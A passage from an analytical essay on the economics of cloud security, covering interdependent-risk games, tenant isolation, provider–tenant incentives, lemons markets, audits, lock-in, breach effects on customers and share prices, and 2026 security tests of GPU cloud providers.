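| Unprotected neighbors | Highest cost at which protection pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
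| 1 | 180 |
| 5 | 118 |
| 9 | 77 |
| 20 | 24 |

If protection costs 185 per tenant, the ten tenants can settle into a state where all protect themselves, or one where none does and each faces an expected loss of 690. The threshold, which is the highest cost at which a tenant would still protect itself when its neighbors don't, approaches zero as the number of unprotected neighbors grows. For ten airlines with the same probabilities, the threshold is still about 181, because a bomb can destroy only one plane and any given airline is unlikely to receive it. The incentive to protect is therefore far weaker when a threat can copy itself than when it can only move from one target to another.

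### What the measure protects against

These results assume that protection does nothing against an infected neighbor. Such models also assume perfect protection against direct attacks, which Naghizadeh and Liu object no security technology provides. Kunreuther and Heal's measure resembles a firewall at the edge of a network. A tenant might instead be able to buy a measure that also stops infections from its neighbor, such as strict controls on each of its own machines.

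With the same probabilities, this measure is worth 280 to a tenant whose neighbor is unprotected but only 200 to one whose neighbor has bought it, because a protected neighbor never passes anything on. One tenant's purchase now weakens the other's incentive to buy rather than strengthens it. If the measure costs between 200 and 280, one tenant buys it and the other free rides, which is also the cheapest outcome for the pair. The tenants under-invest only if it costs between 280 and 360, when neither buys it although one purchase would save the two of them more than it cost.

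In *Network Security and Contagion*, Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013) argue more generally that when one party's protection reduces what others gain from theirs, its benefits to others do not by themselves imply under-investment. They could guarantee under-investment only under additional conditions, including costs that rise steeply enough and networks that are either symmetric or locally shaped like a branching tree. A cloud in which thousands of tenants connect through a few central services is not symmetric, so the presumption of under-investment may not apply to it.

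Tenants can also limit their own damage. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds this option, which it calls self-insurance, to Varian's cases. A tenant that doubts its neighbors might pay for backups, which help after a destructive attack no matter who let the intruder in. But if backups cut its loss from 1,000 to 500, the most it would pay for protection when it has nine unprotected neighbors falls from 77 to 39. It is then less likely to buy protection, which raises its neighbors' risk of infection.

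### Tipping

When a group can settle at either full protection or none, one member changing may be enough to move everyone from one to the other. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, call this tipping and show how it can happen when members impose different amounts of risk on others.

In their network example, two ordinary computers each have a 0.1 probability of a direct breach and a 0.1 probability of infecting the others, while a third has a 0.5 probability of infecting the others. A breach again costs 1,000, and protection costs each ordinary computer's owner 85. When nobody has protection, it is worth buying for an ordinary owner only if it costs less than 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 45, where 0.9 and 0.5 are the probabilities of not being infected by the other two computers. Once the third owner buys protection, this threshold doubles to 90. Both ordinary owners then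 buy it too, and each purchase raises the other's threshold to 100.

If protection cost one of the ordinary owners 95 instead, the change would spread in steps, which Heal and Kunreuther call cascading. The third owner's decision would lead the owner with a cost of 85 to buy protection, and that purchase would lead the owner with a cost of 95 to buy it too.

Whether the group stays protected after a subsidy ends depends on the third owner's costs, which the example does not specify. If its probability of a direct breach is 0.5 and protection costs 450, it will not buy protection while the others have none, because it would then pay at most 405. Once the others are protected, it would pay up to 500, so it will keep its protection without help and a temporary subsidy is enough. If protection cost 600, the third owner would drop it as soon as the subsidy ended, and the risk to the others would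 return.

When each party is equally likely to infect any of the others, the smallest group that can tip the rest into protecting themselves consists of the parties that impose the greatest risk on others. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) adds that this group is also the cheapest to persuade. For a cloud, this suggests starting with the companies whose failure would affect the most others, such as the maker of widely used management software, even if a small tenant has worse security. But tipping works only if the remaining parties would protect themselves once the main danger was gone. In the network example, an ordinary owner facing a cost above 100 would never do so.

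### When protection sends attackers elsewhere

Real intruders often look for easier targets, whereas the analysis so far has assumed that the probability of an attack does not depend on who is protected. Heal and Kunreuther consider airlines that become more likely targets as others improve their screening. They expect this to make tipping easier, because an airline that does not improve its own screening faces a growing risk.

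The pressure to avoid being the least protected can also push security spending too high. The simplest model in *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) has several defenders with one target each and an attacker who sees everyone's protection and strikes the least protected target. If all the defenders have the same partial protection, any one of them can add slightly more and divert the attack to someone else. The others respond in the same way, and the only equilibrium is full protection for everyone, provided full protection costs a defender less than a successful attack.

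Suppose there are ten providers, an attack would cost its victim 1,000, and full protection costs each provider 200. Together, the providers spend 2,000 to prevent a single loss of 1,000. As a group, they would be better off with no protection, and the waste grows with every provider that joins. This result supports the overspending half of Bono's conjecture about displaced attacks.

The model assumes that the attacker always strikes exactly once. Varian, in his notes on adversaries, finds that the attacker gives up if effort costs the defender less, relative to what is at stake, than it costs the attacker. In that case, protection by all ten providers might make attackers quit altogether, which would be worth more than avoiding one loss. The ten-provider calculation also leaves out losses to tenants and other outsiders. If each attack cost them another 9,000, spending 2,000 to prevent it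 would be well worth it.

Lou and colleagues combined displacement with contagion. They simulated networks of 64 linked targets, divided among anywhere from one to 64 owners. When infections rarely spread, dividing the network among more owners led mainly to over-investment. When infections spread easily, a few owners with many targets each could under-invest severely, while 64 separate owners often came close to the best outcome.

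An owner of several linked targets gains little by diverting an attack to a nearby one, since the attack may spread back or hit something else it owns. The central targets that most need protection also tend to lie between different owners' holdings, and the owners leave them exposed. Owners with one target each still compete to make theirs less attractive to attackers than the rest. This competition encourages too much protection, which can offset the underprotection caused by free riding and may leave security near optimal.

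Parts of three real power networks behaved more like the over-investment case, even when failures spread fairly easily. Lou and colleagues show that splitting up control can help or harm security, depending on how easily failures spread. They found the equilibria with an approximate search and did not study clouds, so their results do not show whether a market with three hyperscalers is safer than one with thirty providers.

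Displacement can also discourage protection when tenants differ in size. *Game Theoretic Modeling of Security and Interdependency in a Public Cloud* (Kamhoua, Kwiat and colleagues, 2014) models an attacker and two tenants on the same hypervisor. The attacker first breaks into one tenant's virtual machine and may then take over the hypervisor, which exposes everyone on it. A small tenant can expect the attacker to target its larger neighbor anyway, so it has little reason to spend on security. The large tenant invests more often but remains exposed through the small one. Kamhoua and colleagues found no equilibrium in which every tenant fully invests, and they suggest that large organizations may avoid public clouds for this reason.

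### How isolation changes the weakest link

Kamhoua and colleagues assume that the attacker has to break into a tenant first. In an open public cloud, an attacker may be able to rent a virtual machine instead. The attacker is then the least careful tenant, and the other tenants cannot raise the lowest level of effort by taking more care. Their security depends on whether the provider's isolation holds.

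One partial remedy is to place similar tenants together. Defense One's *Army brings game theory to cloud security* (2019) describes an algorithm that assigns virtual machines to hypervisors so that tenants with weak security are less likely to expose those with strong security. In the worked example, if the two low-cost companies shared a machine and the high-cost one had its own, the pair would reach 0.90 and the third would stay at 0.60. The total net benefit would be 15.7, compared with 12.5 if all three shared a machine and 14.3 if they also cooperated perfectly. However, a provider would need to know which tenants are careful and would lose some of the savings from pooling.

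Isolation can also make each tenant's safety depend less on its neighbors. Brooks made this point about Hirshleifer's island, where a resident who doesn't trust the neighbor's dyke can build a wall around all of his own land. If two people each own half of a square island, they need dykes along only its four sides when they cooperate, but walling off the boundary between them adds the equivalent of a fifth side. Stronger isolation in a cloud likewise costs money that tenants would not need to spend if they were all perfectly careful.

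Layered isolation puts several barriers, rather than one, between a tenant and a neighboring intruder. Suppose a tenant's data has three barriers, each of which independently fails 10% of the time. If they guard three separate entrances and an intruder needs only one, the chance of a breach is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If they all stand on the only route in, the intruder must get past all three, and the chance falls to 0.1³, or 0.1%. The weakest barrier matters most when the entrances are separate, but one strong barrier can make up for two poor ones when all three are on the same route.

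The 0.1% figure holds only if the barriers fail independently. If one stolen administrator password or one flaw in shared software has a 1% chance of defeating all three, the overall risk is about 1.1%, or eleven times as high. Adding a fourth barrier that relies on the same password would hardly help. Layers also protect only the routes they cover, so if a forgotten connection bypasses them, security again depends on the weakest link.

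Isolation also gives tenants more reason to protect themselves. In Kunreuther and Heal's game, suppose a provider adds a barrier that stops nine out of ten infections between tenants, reducing the contagion probability from 0.1 to 0.01. A tenant with nine unprotected neighbors will now buy protection at any cost below about 183, compared with 77 before. If protection costs 150, the barrier makes it worthwhile for every tenant, even one that expects all the others to remain careless. Limiting how many neighbors an infection can reach also strengthens the incentive. Kunreuther and Heal observed that residents of apartment buildings have more reason to install sprinklers if a fire can spread to only a few other apartments.

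Free riding can return when different parties are responsible for different layers. In a model from *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026), two parties each build a barrier, and the system is safe if at least one barrier works. Suppose a provider and a tenant each value safety at 100, and a barrier that works with probability x costs its builder 100x². Each relies partly on the other and chooses x = 1/3, so the system is safe 56% of the time. If each instead planned as if the other's barrier did not exist, both would choose x = 1/2, the system would be safe 75% of the time, and each party's net benefit would rise from 44 to 50. Once each party values safety at more than about 156, this cautious rule leaves both worse off than relying on each other, because they spend too much duplicating each other's protection.

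## What customers can do about a provider's security

A tenant that doubts its provider's security can strengthen its own defenses, choose a safer provider at the start, or switch later. If enough tenants did any of these, providers would have more reason to consider the losses that now fall on others. How much pressure tenants can apply depends on which security barriers they control, what they can find out before they buy, and what it costs them to switch providers.

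### How tenants and providers respond to each other

Moral hazard exists on both sides of a cloud contract. The tenant cannot see whether the provider delays an update, and the provider often cannot see whether the tenant's staff reuse passwords. Repayment alone does not solve the problem. A provider that promises to repay everything a breach costs the tenant has a strong reason to be careful, but the tenant then has almost none. A liability cap that leaves the loss with the tenant reverses these incentives.

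*Economics of Cloud Security* (Jacob, Raghunathan and Yang, 2015) models the relationship between provider and tenant, with the type of service determining how much control each has. In the model, their security efforts may substitute for or reinforce each other. For example, suppose a breach would cost the tenant 100, and a barrier that works with probability y costs the tenant 100y². The tenant's best choice of y depends on how well the provider's barrier works and where it is placed.

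| Position of the two barriers | Tenant's barrier if the provider's works 20% of the time | Tenant's barrier if the provider's works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| On the same route, so an intruder must pass both | Works 40% of the time | Works 10% of the time |
| At separate entrances, so an intruder needs to pass only one | Works 10% of the time | Works 40% of the time |

When an intruder must get past both the provider's and the tenant's defenses, the tenant has little to gain from its own effort unless the provider is careless. When the intruder can get in through either one, a careless provider leads the tenant to give up on its own defenses, because the intruder will probably get in through the provider anyway. If the provider's barrier works 20% of the time, the tenant's data is safe at most 20% of the time, however much the tenant spends. Isolation between tenants is usually a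 barrier of this second kind, since a tenant's strong passwords do nothing to stop a neighbor who breaks through the hypervisor.

Jacob and colleagues also found that tenants do not necessarily put more effort into security when they rent machines than when they use finished software, although they control more of it. Tenants may even cut their effort when security gets cheaper for them. This could happen if the lower cost attracts more customers to the cloud, which gives the provider more to lose. Suppose an attack must get past both the provider's barrier and the tenant's. The cost of the tenant's barrier falls by a fifth, and the provider responds by improving its own barrier so that it stops 50% of attacks instead of 20%. The tenant then lets its barrier slip from 40% to 31%, but it is still safer than before, because the chance that an attack succeeds falls from 48% to 34%.

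The provider can also reduce its security effort. Yang, Jacob and Raghunathan (2021), in *Cloud Service Model's Role in Provider and User Security Investment Incentives*, found that tenants who stand to lose more from a breach put more effort into security, and that a provider with low running costs then profits by putting in less. Depending on its running costs, the provider can also free ride when its tenants are similar in how much they value the cloud or would lose in a breach.

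The effect appears in the earlier example of a provider and a tenant who each value safety at 100 and each build a barrier that works a third of the time. If the tenant's potential loss rises to 150, it builds a barrier that works 60% of the time, and the provider lets its own drop to 20%. The chance that the system is safe rises from 56% to 68%. However, the tenant's spending rises from 11 to 36 while the provider's falls from 11 to 4, so the tenant pays for the improvement and for part of the provider's share.

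Attackers also respond to how a provider and its customer divide responsibility for security. In a model by Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), the attacker tries hardest when the split is somewhere in the middle, and the provider and customer then free ride on each other. If the two agree on refunds without accounting for the attacker's response, they may spend too much or too little on security.

Tenants also need information to protect themselves. They can look for intruders only in the records their provider gives them, and for years Microsoft charged extra for some of the most useful ones.

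### Capital One and the customer's fault

The 2019 breach at Capital One shows how hard it can be to agree on whose effort fell short. Schneier and Herr blame both Amazon and the bank, but a reader who commented on their essay blamed only the bank, arguing that it had misconfigured basic services and that breaches on Amazon's cloud generally come from such mistakes.

Neither account is an investigation, and the two sides disagree mostly about where the provider's job ends. If a service accepts a dangerous setting without a warning, they can dispute whether the service is flawed or whoever chose the setting made a mistake. Amazon's shared responsibility model assigns that mistake to the customer. But if Mogull is right about the safer defaults that Amazon introduced afterward, Amazon could have prevented the resulting harm.

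Correcting a dangerous setting may be much cheaper for the provider than for its tenants. Suppose 10,000 tenants would each have to spend $2,000 to find and correct the setting, while the provider could change the default for all of them for $1 million. The tenants' work would cost $20 million if all of them did it, and some would not. The party at fault for a breach under the contract may therefore not be the one that could have prevented it most cheaply.

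This weakens the claim that most cloud failures are the customer's fault, which rests on forecasts like Gartner's 95% and on practitioners' impressions. The claim may well be true as a count of incidents, but a count doesn't show who causes most of the damage. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of 100 failures are customers' mistakes that expose one tenant each, and the other five are provider failures that expose 1,000 tenants each. The provider would then account for 5% of the failures and 98% of the exposed tenants.

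Providers have some reason to prevent their customers' mistakes. Another commenter on the essay wrote that Amazon had quietly recognized that such mistakes were bad for business and was building tools to check customers' settings. This account fits Mogull's view that providers suffer when the public blames them for their customers' errors.

### Whether buyers can recognize a secure provider

Schneier and Herr argue that customers can't identify the safer providers, and so can't reward them with their business. Providers publish a lot of information about their security, but customers can't work out from it which threats a provider has planned for, or how. Customers also struggle to trace how cloud services and their own networks depend on each other. Schneier and Herr call the result a "lemons market".

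The term comes from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 article on the used-car market. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Sellers know whether their cars are good, but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale is now worse, so buyers offer even less, and more owners withdraw. In the extreme case only lemons are left, although many buyers would have paid a fair price for a good car if they could recognize one.

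Suppose a careful cloud provider spends $100 a month to serve a tenant, and a careless one spends $80. The tenant would pay $120 for the careful service and $85 for the careless one. If half the providers are careful and the tenant can't tell which, it will pay up to $102.50, and careful providers just cover their costs. If fewer than about 43% are careful, the most the tenant will pay drops below $100 and the careful providers leave. Tenants then get a service worth $5 more than it costs to provide, instead of one worth $20 more than its cost.

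A provider can also change the quality of its product after the sale, which a used-car dealer generally can't. At a price of $102.50, a careful provider earns $2.50 a month from each tenant. If it cut its security to the careless level and nobody noticed, it would earn $22.50. Careful providers therefore have a reason to become careless even when there are enough of them to keep the price above their costs.

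As evidence that security varies, Schneier and Herr cite work by Dan Geer and Wade Baker on how common severe security weaknesses were at the ten largest cloud providers. The lemons argument predicts this variation, but it would also appear if some tenants knowingly chose a cheaper and riskier service. The comparison with used cars is also imperfect, because the owner of a used car sells it once, while a provider bills the same tenants every month and may lose years of income if they discover that it has been careless. Large customers can also employ people to question the provider, so the lemons argument fits best where buyers are small and the provider is new.

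### What an audit certificate reveals

Providers usually answer buyers' doubts with the results of an independent audit. Two common examples are the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, and the ISO 27001 certificate, which confirms that a company has a system for managing security risks. A "Type 2" SOC 2 report covers several months. The auditor examines samples to check, for instance, whether the company removed access for employees who left. The report lists the failures the auditor found, which a tenant could hardly learn about any other way.

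The provider pays the auditor and decides which services the audit covers. The audit report may also leave out the controls of the provider's own suppliers, so a software company can have a clean report while running on an unaudited GPU cloud. An auditor may also confirm that engineers review the firewall rules every quarter without testing whether one tenant can reach another's data. Schneier and Herr saw a similar limit in FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, which focused more on individual services than on a provider's underlying design.

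Suppose again that half of all providers are careful, and that 95% of careful providers and 60% of careless ones would pass an audit. A certified provider then has a 61% chance of being careful, compared with 50% for a provider chosen at random, so the most a tenant would pay rises only from $102.50 to about $106. A provider that fails has only an 11% chance of being careful. With pass rates like these, a certificate helps buyers avoid the worst providers but does little to help them choose among those that pass. A careful provider that wants to charge more would need a harder test that careless rivals usually fail.

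### How security leads to growth and lock-in

Clement and Arce (2025), in *Dynamics of Shared Security in the Cloud*, modeled what happens when providers and tenants make these decisions repeatedly. In each period, a tenant chooses how much to use the cloud and how much to spend on security, and the provider chooses its own security spending. The tenant's net benefit in a period is

(1 − p(V)c) b(y) − ks − λS

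where y is the tenant's usage and b(y) is the benefit it brings. The provider's vulnerability, V, determines the probability of a breach, p(V), and a breach destroys a fraction c of the benefit. The tenant buys s units of security at a cost of k each. S is the security that the provider and all its tenants have built up there by the previous period, and λ measures how strongly that accumulated security ties the tenant to the provider.

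Vulnerability rises with every tenant's usage and falls with everyone's security spending, and part of it carries over from one period to the next. Usage plausibly raises vulnerability because a busier cloud holds more data and has more accounts and connections to attack.

The *Appendix for Dynamics of Shared Security in the Cloud* proves that tenants use a provider more when it has more accumulated security. The extra use cancels some of the added protection. Suppose ten tenants each use 10 units of computing, and everyone's security spending offsets 60 of the 100 units of exposure, leaving 40. If spending rises enough to offset 80 units and usage stays the same, exposure falls to 20. But if the safer cloud leads each tenant to use 11.5 units, exposure is 35, and three-quarters of the improvement is lost.

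Free riding adds to the effect. In the model, each tenant gains less from its own security spending when the provider or another tenant spends more. When other tenants raise the provider's security, a tenant increases its usage more than its own protection, so it adds more to the provider's vulnerability. Clement and Arce conclude that vulnerability increases over time.

Tenants expand their use because the extra use is worth more to them than the extra risk, so this need not leave them worse off. A hospital, for example, may sensibly move its patient records to a cloud that has become safer. But in the model the patients have no part in that decision, and a breach of the cloud would now expose records that used to be stored elsewhere.

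The model then adds a second provider that tenants can switch to. Switching costs more when the first provider has more accumulated security, some of which comes from the tenants' own investments. A tenant that has spent years writing access rules for one cloud, for example, may have to rewrite them for another. The first provider therefore needs only enough security to make its tenants indifferent between staying and leaving. Clement and Arce show that tenants may stay even when their provider is more vulnerable and has less accumulated security than its rival.

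Rearranging the condition for two similar providers shows how strongly competition pushes security up. Let d be what a tenant gains from one more unit of accumulated security, and λ what that unit adds to the cost of switching. The security needed to stop tenants from switching is then 2d / (λ + d) times the minimum that makes the cloud worth using. When d is 0.8, this gives the following multiples.

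| Switching cost per unit of security (λ) | Security needed to stop tenants from switching, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 133% |
| 0.8 | 100% |
| 2.4 | 50% |

When switching providers is easy, tenants benefit because competition forces their provider to offer a third more security than the minimum. When switching is hard, competition alone would require only half the minimum, so the provider can stop at the minimum. The first situation can also turn into the second. A provider may invest heavily in security to win tenants, who benefit from it but find it harder to leave as their own investments accumulate.

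The condition relies on an approximation of tenants' benefits, and the values in the table are invented. Whether real tenants are in the top row or the bottom one depends on how much it costs them to switch providers.

### How many customers leave

Switching cloud providers appears to be very difficult in Britain. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) found that fewer than 1% of customers switch each year. Providers charge egress fees for moving data out, and these fees are largest relative to total spending for small customers and those with a lot of stored data. Services also differ in their features and interfaces, and a customer's staff may know only one provider's tools. Many customers think the benefits of switching don't justify the expense and effort.

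The 1% covers every reason for leaving, so it does not measure how customers react to a breach. It may also be low partly because satisfied customers have no reason to switch. But the CMA concluded that the barriers lock customers into their first choice of provider. Some customers use several clouds, which lets them move part of their work more easily, but this is uncommon among small and medium-sized customers. Even large customers generally spend most with one provider.

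Governments have started to lower these barriers. The EU's Data Act limits what providers can charge for switching, and some providers responded by letting departing customers move their data for free, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. In March 2026, the CMA announced that Microsoft and Amazon would take steps on egress fees and interoperability. By October it had concluded that further action was possible, according to *Business software and cloud services* (2026). In November, it asked cloud developers about the tools that control who can access what. A tenant that moves may have to rebuild its access rules, along with other security investments, so making those rules portable would reduce λ in Clement and Arce's model.

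Mobile phone companies give some idea of how customers behave when leaving is easier. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest, suffered a major data breach in April 2025. It lost a net 720,000 subscribers to other companies between April 19 and July 14, according to Daum's *SKT's operating profit plummets 37% on year in Q2 after data breach*. That was about 3% of the roughly 25 million it once had, a larger share than British cloud providers lose in a year for all reasons combined.

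SK Telecom waived its exit fees for ten days in July, and about 166,000 customers left for its two main rivals, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Over 160,000 Leave SK Telecom During Penalty Waiver Period*. That averages about 16,600 a day, with 42,000 leaving on the final day. In May, when the fees still applied, about 11,500 a day left for the same two companies, based on figures from The Korea Times (2025). This comparison does not isolate the effect of the fees, because some customers may have waited for the waiver and others may have stopped caring about the breach by July.

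After the breach, SK Telecom's third-quarter operating profit fell by 91%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT's Operating Profit Plunges 91%*. The article also reports a compensation program worth about 500 billion won, so much of the damage came from payments and discounts to customers who stayed.

Customers who leave a breached company may not find a safer one. SK Telecom's rival KT also had a breach, which led to unauthorized payments from customers' phones. KT waived its exit fees from December 31, and more than 216,000 subscribers left in the first eleven days, about three-quarters of them for SK Telecom (The Korea Times, 2026). Discounts or the improvements SK Telecom made after its own breach may have attracted them, but they may also have had no good way to compare the companies' security, as the lemons argument suggests.

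Business customers may respond by buying less rather than leaving. In July 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed many of its customers' computers. CrowdStrike (2025) reported 97% gross retention, the share of the previous year's recurring revenue that it kept before counting any growth, for the quarter that ended in April 2025. But net retention, which includes growth in spending by existing customers, fell from 119% to 112% between January 2024 and January 2025, according to the business data site Latka. On recurring revenue of about $3.4 billion, that seven-point drop was worth about $240 million a year.

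Some of that decline might have occurred without the outage, and the outage was not a breach. The effect also seems to have faded. In August 2026, CrowdStrike reported that recurring revenue had grown 25% in a year and that both retention rates had increased.

In the cloud too, slower growth could matter more than customers leaving. British spending on cloud services grew by almost 30% a year from 2020 to 2024, according to the CMA. A tenant that loses trust in its provider can put new projects elsewhere without moving its old ones.

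In the Gordon–Loeb example, where outside losses are nine times the provider's own, the provider would spend the amount that is best for everyone if a successful attack also cost it $7.2 million in lost profit. (Multiplying this by the 50% chance of an attack gives the $3.6 million used earlier.) Suppose the provider makes $20 million a year in profit from its tenants and expects to keep them for five more years. If an extra 3% of them leave after a breach, it loses $3 million, less than half of what is needed. If it also loses new business worth 5% of its current profit over the same five years, the total reaches $8 million, which is enough. Data on how breaches affect cloud providers' new sales would therefore be more useful than a count of departing tenants.

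### How share prices respond to breaches

Schneier and Herr also argue that investors do not punish cloud companies, because share prices fall only slightly and temporarily after a breach. Researchers test such claims with event studies, which compare how a company's shares moved around the day of the news with an estimate of how they would normally have moved, given the rest of the market.

*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) used this method on reports of attacks on American companies. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) applied stricter statistical tests to a smaller sample. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) studied the filings that US rules have required listed companies to make since 2023 after incidents important enough to matter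 to investors.

| Study | Sample | Average change in share price | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776 reports, 2012–2022 | −0.30% over three days | Mostly very large companies |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 167 incidents at 73 companies, 2012–2022 | About −0.8% over three days | Excludes companies worth less than $300 million |
| Block | 54 filings by 36 companies, up to November 2025 | −3.07% from the day before the filing to five trading days after | Does not subtract movements in the wider market |

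The first two studies support the claim that the average fall is small. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero when they extend the period to 11 days. Maréchal and colleagues' estimate is indistinguishable from zero even over three days, once they allow for shares becoming more volatile after an incident and for similar companies' shares moving together. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025) cites a review of 63 earlier studies that found a comparable average fall of 0.953%.

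The size of the fall varies widely around the average. Maréchal and colleagues found a fall of about 1.3% for incidents in which data leaked, although the evidence was not strong. In Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's sample, companies attacked for the first time lost 0.79%, while those attacked before lost 0.14%. Investors may already have lowered their valuation of companies with a poor record, so a small fall after the latest breach need not mean they are indifferent to security.

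Block found that share prices fell 7.49% for companies worth less than $2 billion and rose 0.43% for larger ones. The small group contained only 24 filings, and because Block used raw price changes, a general decline in small companies' shares could explain part of the gap. The result is therefore weak evidence that investors discipline small providers, though such discipline would be encouraging because these providers have less of a reputation to protect.

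Whether the falls are temporary is less clear. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events* cites a study that matched breached companies with similar unaffected ones and found that the breached companies underperformed by 15% to 18% over the following year. Maréchal and colleagues cite another that put the one-year figure at 3.5% and found that breached banks lost deposits and other breached companies lost sales. But it is hard to separate the effect of a breach from everything else that happens to a company over a year. Badly managed companies may be more likely both to suffer breaches and to perform poorly.

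*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that all these studies measure the cost investors expect rather than the actual cost, and that they miss every breach a company never announces. New disclosure rules have also changed which breaches become public, so results from before and after 2023 are not directly comparable. The choice of benchmark can also affect the results. Ostertag and Stanek (2025) criticize an earlier analysis of 118 companies for comparing them all with the Nasdaq index and for not explaining how it selected the breaches.

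None of the three samples consists of cloud providers. Amazon and Microsoft also have many other businesses, so even a serious loss of cloud customers might move their share prices only slightly.

A small percentage fall can still be a large loss. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali multiply the 0.30% fall by the average company's value of $206 billion to get a loss of $619 million. This may be too high because a few giant companies raise the average value and may have lost a smaller percentage than the rest. Maréchal and colleagues put the median loss at $123 million before correcting their statistical tests.

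A security program that costs $50 million a year and reduces the annual probability of a breach by 10 percentage points would pay for itself if a breach cost shareholders $619 million, but not if it cost them $123 million. Neither figure includes losses to tenants or to the people whose records the tenants hold, and those losses may barely affect the provider's share price.

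## What security tests of GPU clouds found

Tenants can rarely test a provider's isolation before they sign a contract, but outsiders have tested some GPU clouds. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, published their results in August as *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*. At several providers, the testers could see information about other tenants, and at one they showed that a tenant could run programs on another tenant's machines. They did not need to discover any new flaws to do this.

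### What the testers could examine

For its ClusterMAX ratings, SemiAnalysis tests clusters that providers supply, using them as a paying customer would. In earlier rounds, the testers mainly checked whether the software was up to date. During the 2026 round, they began giving providers free, full security audits.

A customer inside a cluster can see which software is out of date and whether other tenants' machines are visible, but not how the provider stores its own passwords, who can enter the building, or whether anyone would notice an intruder. Nanos and colleagues learned some of this by interviewing providers and their customers about how the systems work, but they looked only lightly at many other providers, such as those that rent out single machines.

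The testers relied on public descriptions of flaws, some more than three years old, and on help from AI models. In most cases they only had to compare the installed software version with the oldest safe one, or check a setting. They built one working attack in an afternoon, so the effort would hardly deter a criminal. They used it only against a second account of their own.

The testers gave every provider in the main tests the findings about its service, instructions for fixing the problems and a 90-day deadline. When a provider was slow, unresponsive or hostile, the testers also told its customers, prospective customers and investors. No deadline expired. The testers checked some fixes themselves and accepted written confirmation of others, which is weaker evidence because a provider can wrongly believe it has fixed a problem.

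### Failures that exposed other tenants

Nanos and colleagues are most critical of designs in which a single mistake exposes other tenants. One provider ran several tenants' machines through a shared management system built with the vCluster software. The testers could see other tenants' project names and details of the hardware. All the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, the rules separating tenants on the network did not work properly, and outsiders could reach parts of the system over the internet. These faults gave a tenant three possible ways to take over another's machines, and the testers demonstrated one. They had to follow up several times over a few months before the provider fixed the problems, mainly by updating the software and following its maker's advice.

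Outdated software also left several providers that run customers' programs in containers open to attack. A container separates programs from one another but, unlike a virtual machine, does not give each its own operating system. Using a flaw that Nvidia had already fixed, the testers broke out of their containers and took control of the virtual machines underneath. Those virtual machines still separated the testers from other tenants, and they did not try to break out of them.

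At another provider, the monitoring system exposed other tenants' data. The testers' dashboard showed another tenant's machine. After reporting this, they found that the credential behind the dashboard could read every tenant's logs and measurements, because the provider had separated tenants only in what each dashboard displayed. The tenants included banks, telecom companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of one of the world's ten largest economies. The provider fixed the problem within a week, and the testers confirmed the fix.

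The information they list from this system includes how busy each tenant's chips were, how much storage it used, the names of its projects and how many AI requests it served. It also reveals the customers of companies that resell the provider's chips. The list contains records about tenants' work but no documents or model weights. A rival could still use these records to estimate a company's business, and an intruder could use them to choose a target.

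Two other clusters lacked proper separation on the network that connects GPUs. On the first, the testers could see 532 machines and other endpoints, including some that belonged to other customers, and did not investigate further. On the second, they could find 80 machines, but a basic connection test between their own four failed. The second cluster's provider also held a single key that gave full control of every machine in the cluster to anyone who had it, including a thief.

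### How common the failures are

Nanos and colleagues give no failure rate, although their article has "most" in its title. The four cases above in which testers could see other tenants come from at most four of the 25 providers (16%). The container flaw affected an unspecified number of other providers. The share with a serious flaw could therefore be a minority or a large majority, and providers may differ greatly in how much damage an intruder could do.

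The sample could be biased in either direction. Providers supplied these clusters knowing that SemiAnalysis would test them, and a company with poor security might prefer not to take part. But test clusters may also be less finished than the ones paying customers receive. The provider of the second badly separated network said this was true of its cluster, because it had skipped a security setting in its rush to hand over the machines.

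SemiAnalysis did not name the providers with the worst failures. Anonymity probably encourages providers to cooperate, but it prevents tenants from avoiding those companies and other researchers from repeating the tests. It also gives tenants as much reason to suspect careful providers as careless ones, which is the central problem in the lemons argument.

The tests do not show that GPU clouds are less secure than hyperscalers, because the article gives no comparable results for attempts to reach other tenants at a hyperscaler. In one comparison of software versions, Microsoft's Azure passed all four checks, while an unnamed GPU cloud with a low rating failed all four. But Azure had an outdated version of the software that controls Nvidia's chips in both environments where the testers checked it.

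SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells subscriptions, market models and consulting, and alarming findings attract readers. When it launched the ratings, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) stated in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that none of the company's pay from clients depended on them. SemiAnalysis also published results that weakened its case. It expected to find that AI had greatly increased the number of published software flaws, but most of the statistical tests in its 2026 article showed no clear effect.

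Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) published the full ratings in September as *ClusterMAX 3.0*. They reviewed 77 of the 323 providers they track and gave medals to 19. Nebius joined CoreWeave in the top tier, Google rose to the second, and Azure fell from the second to the third. The tiers combine security with performance, reliability, support and price, so a tenant can't tell from a medal how secure a provider is. For example, Azure was in the second tier when it failed the check on its chip software.

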